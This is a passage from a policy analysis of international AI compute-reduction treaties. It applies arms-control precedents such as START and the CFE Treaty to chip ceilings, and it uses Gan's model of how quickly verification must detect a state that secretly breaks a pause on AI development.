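The illustration assumes that A still has 100 units when the treaty takes effect. But stocks of AI chips would probably grow between signature and entry into force, a gap that lasted 40 months for START I.

The table applies each treaty's delay to two growth rates. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, while Epoch AI measured growth of 2.6-fold over the past year.

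| Treaty | Months from signature to entry into force | Growth if compute doubles every six months | Growth at 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 6 | 2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| New START | 10 | 3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| CFE | 20 | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| START I | 40 | 100-fold | 24-fold |

With START I's delay and the faster rate, A would sign with 100 units and have about 10,000 when the treaty took effect. The CFE rule used the greater of a state's holdings at signature and at entry into force, so A's liability would be 9,980 units, and it would have to remove a quarter of that by month 16. A would then have about 7,500 units left, 75 times as many as when it signed.

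If the treaty instead fixed common ceilings at signature, A's parliament would be unlikely to ratify it. A would have to scrap more than 99 percent of its chips, most of them new, to get from 10,000 units to 80 by month 16.

States that expect an agreement might also buy chips faster. Barnett warns that a government that foresees a ban on advanced AI might stockpile compute so that it still has some outside the monitoring system afterwards. The CFE rule would require a state to eliminate its declared purchases by the last deadline, but those purchases would let it keep more chips until then.

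### Rules for a growing stock

The simplest remedy is a freeze on new chips from the day of signature. The INF Treaty banned production only once it entered into force, but that was less than six months after signature. There is a precedent for earlier application in the CFE Treaty, which included a protocol for provisionally applying some of its terms before entry into force.

The parties could also date the baseline a few weeks before they sign, as the INF parties did. A date in the past gives no party a reason to hurry to buy chips to raise its baseline. The INF Treaty also required the parties to update their data every six months, according to the treaty text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

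With a fixed baseline, the percentages become fixed national ceilings of 80, 52 and 20 units for A, and 35, 28 and 20 for B. If A bought another 50 units after the baseline date, it would have to scrap those as well to meet its first ceiling. Factories could deliver chips already on order to monitored storage until the parties agreed what to do with them.

*Short stages* would also help. If chips become three times as useful each year, they become 4.3 times as useful in 16 months, which far outweighs A's first cut of 20 percent. In three months, they become only about 1.3 times as useful, and a cut of 24 percent would cancel the gain. Inspectors would have to work quickly. According to the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, the CFE Treaty set aside 120 days for checking the baseline and, during that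 period, allowed each state to scrap equipment at no more than two sites at a time. Chips would become over 40 percent more useful in 120 days, so the first cuts should start while inspectors are still checking the baseline.

The third remedy is a *formula*. The parties would agree on a path for effective compute and divide it by the expected gain from better methods:

chip ceiling in month t = agreed effective compute ÷ g^(t/12)

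where g is the yearly gain. If the parties want effective compute to follow the original percentage schedule and g is 3, the ceilings are:

| | A's effective compute | A's chip ceiling | B's effective compute | B's chip ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 16 | 80 | 18.5 | 35 | 8.1 |
| Month 28 | 52 | 4.0 | 28 | 2.2 |
| Month 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |

By the first deadline, A would already be below 20 units, the final target in the original schedule. By the last, it would have scrapped 99.5 percent of its chips. It is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that, since hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI would also lose nearly all their computing power. Even keeping A's effective compute at 100 would require a cut to 2.6 units. If the yearly gain is anywhere near threefold, chip cuts can delay progress, but using them to reverse it would take away much of the computing power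 that ordinary users need. Parties that wanted a lasting reduction would probably also need restrictions on research like those in the MIRI draft.

The formula also needs a value for g, and the estimates that Barnett cites run from 3 to 60. The treaty could set a default, such as a ceiling that falls by two thirds each year unless both parties agree on another figure, so that a deadlock in the treaty's commission would not stop the reductions. But a default would favor whichever party prefers it, because that party can refuse every change.

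The last remedy is *regular revision of the unit*. H100-equivalents already understate the growth in capacity for running AI agents, and a unit that is fair when the treaty is signed could be misleading 40 months later. Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their draft as guesses needing further study. They point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Updates to the CFE Treaty's lists of equipment types did not count as amendments, so the parties did not have to ratify them.

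Revisions to the unit could still cause disputes, because they would change how much each state must cut. If a revision made B's chips count for a quarter more, B's original stock would count as 50 units instead of 40, and its liability would rise from 20 to 30. The parties could limit such disputes by revising the unit on fixed dates and applying the change only to later stages.

### How long a rival has to respond

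The schedule so far shows what each state keeps, but not whether either would notice cheating in time to respond. A 1989 US government paper on START verification, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's model of a pause with growing chip stocks gives figures for the time available.

It begins with the *response window*, the time a country has to act after its rival secretly resumes development. In the example, the follower is six months behind the leader. Each month, its progress is

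own research + δ × (the remaining gap)

where δ is the share of the gap that it closes by picking up the leader's methods. Gan calls this diffusion and sets δ at about 11 percent a month. At first, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. It fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it was only six months behind.

The follower's research speeds up as its compute grows. Gan assumes that research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year if compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. After two years of compliance, the window has fallen from 12 months to 5.74.

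Next, Gan works out how much monitoring would *deter a secret advance*. Each country gets 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. If the other side catches the cheat within the window, it restarts its own programme and the two end up racing. Gan treats detection as random, at an average of m findings a month. The chance that a cheat goes undetected through a window of w months is then e^(−mw). Complying is the better choice when

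e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings a month, or a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough because a cheat that fails loses most of the benefit of cooperation. But anyone who cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which is not much comfort if the result could be a catastrophe.

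The model then calculates how much monitoring each country will support. Cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than racing, and Gan sets the burden of monitoring at 27 points for each finding a month. Neither country will therefore support more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings a month.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
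|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

When the window is 6.89 months, the monitoring needed equals the most that either country will accept. The window reaches that length at month 18.9, after which the two sides can no longer sustain voluntary cooperation.

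The date depends on assumed inputs. The lag and the catch-up time come from AI Futures Project judgements, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control behind the payoffs. Changing the inputs moves the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
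| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. If what matters is reaching that level first, the follower gains nothing by cheating. The model is better evidence that the window shrinks than that cooperation ends on any particular date.

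Because the window shrinks, inspectors must detect cheating faster as the pause goes on. A rule that they must detect it within ten months would work at the start of Gan's pause, when the window is 12 months. A year later, the window is 8.61 months, and the same rule would let the follower overtake before inspectors had to detect the cheating. The first stage of the CFE schedule lasts 16 months, which is longer than even the opening window, so if A waited for the first deadline to check on B, it could discover cheating four months too late.

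### What a cap or a cut would do to the window

Gan's window shrinks because compute grows during the pause, so a treaty that capped or cut compute should slow or stop this. Gan does not model a reduction schedule, but solving the same equation with different amounts of compute for the follower gives a rough estimate of the effect. The last row assumes that better methods speed up research as much as extra chips would.

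| Follower's compute during the pause | Window at the start (months) | Window after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months, as in Gan's example | 12 | 5.7 |
| Frozen | 15 | 15 |
| Halved at the start, then frozen | 18 | 18 |
| Cut by 80 percent at the start, then frozen | 21 | 21 |
| Frozen, but methods improve threefold a year | 12.5 | 7 |

A freeze provides most of the benefit after two years, as in the worked schedule. B's cut from 40 units to 20 would add about three months. Deeper cuts add little because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's methods, which takes few chips. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would extend the opening window from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would extend it only to 13.3. Better security at the leader's laboratories might therefore extend the window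 more than a modest limit on chips would.

If methods keep improving threefold a year, a freeze on chips loses much of its value. After two years the window falls to about seven months, and cooperation would end around month 25 by Gan's test. To keep the window from shrinking, the parties would have to cut the follower's chips by about two thirds every year, the same rate as in the ceiling formula.

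These results also assume that the follower has no hidden chips. If B had secretly kept 20 units beyond its declared 20, its cut would have added no time.

Cuts could also slow the response to cheating. If A had shredded 80 of its 100 units, it would have to restart its research with the remaining 20, at less than half its former speed. If A had put the chips in monitored storage instead, reinstalling them might take a month or two. In Gan's example, a delay that long ends cooperation four to eight months earlier. B could bring back its stored chips too, and if it planned to cheat, it could prepare to reinstall them before A knew it needed to do the same.
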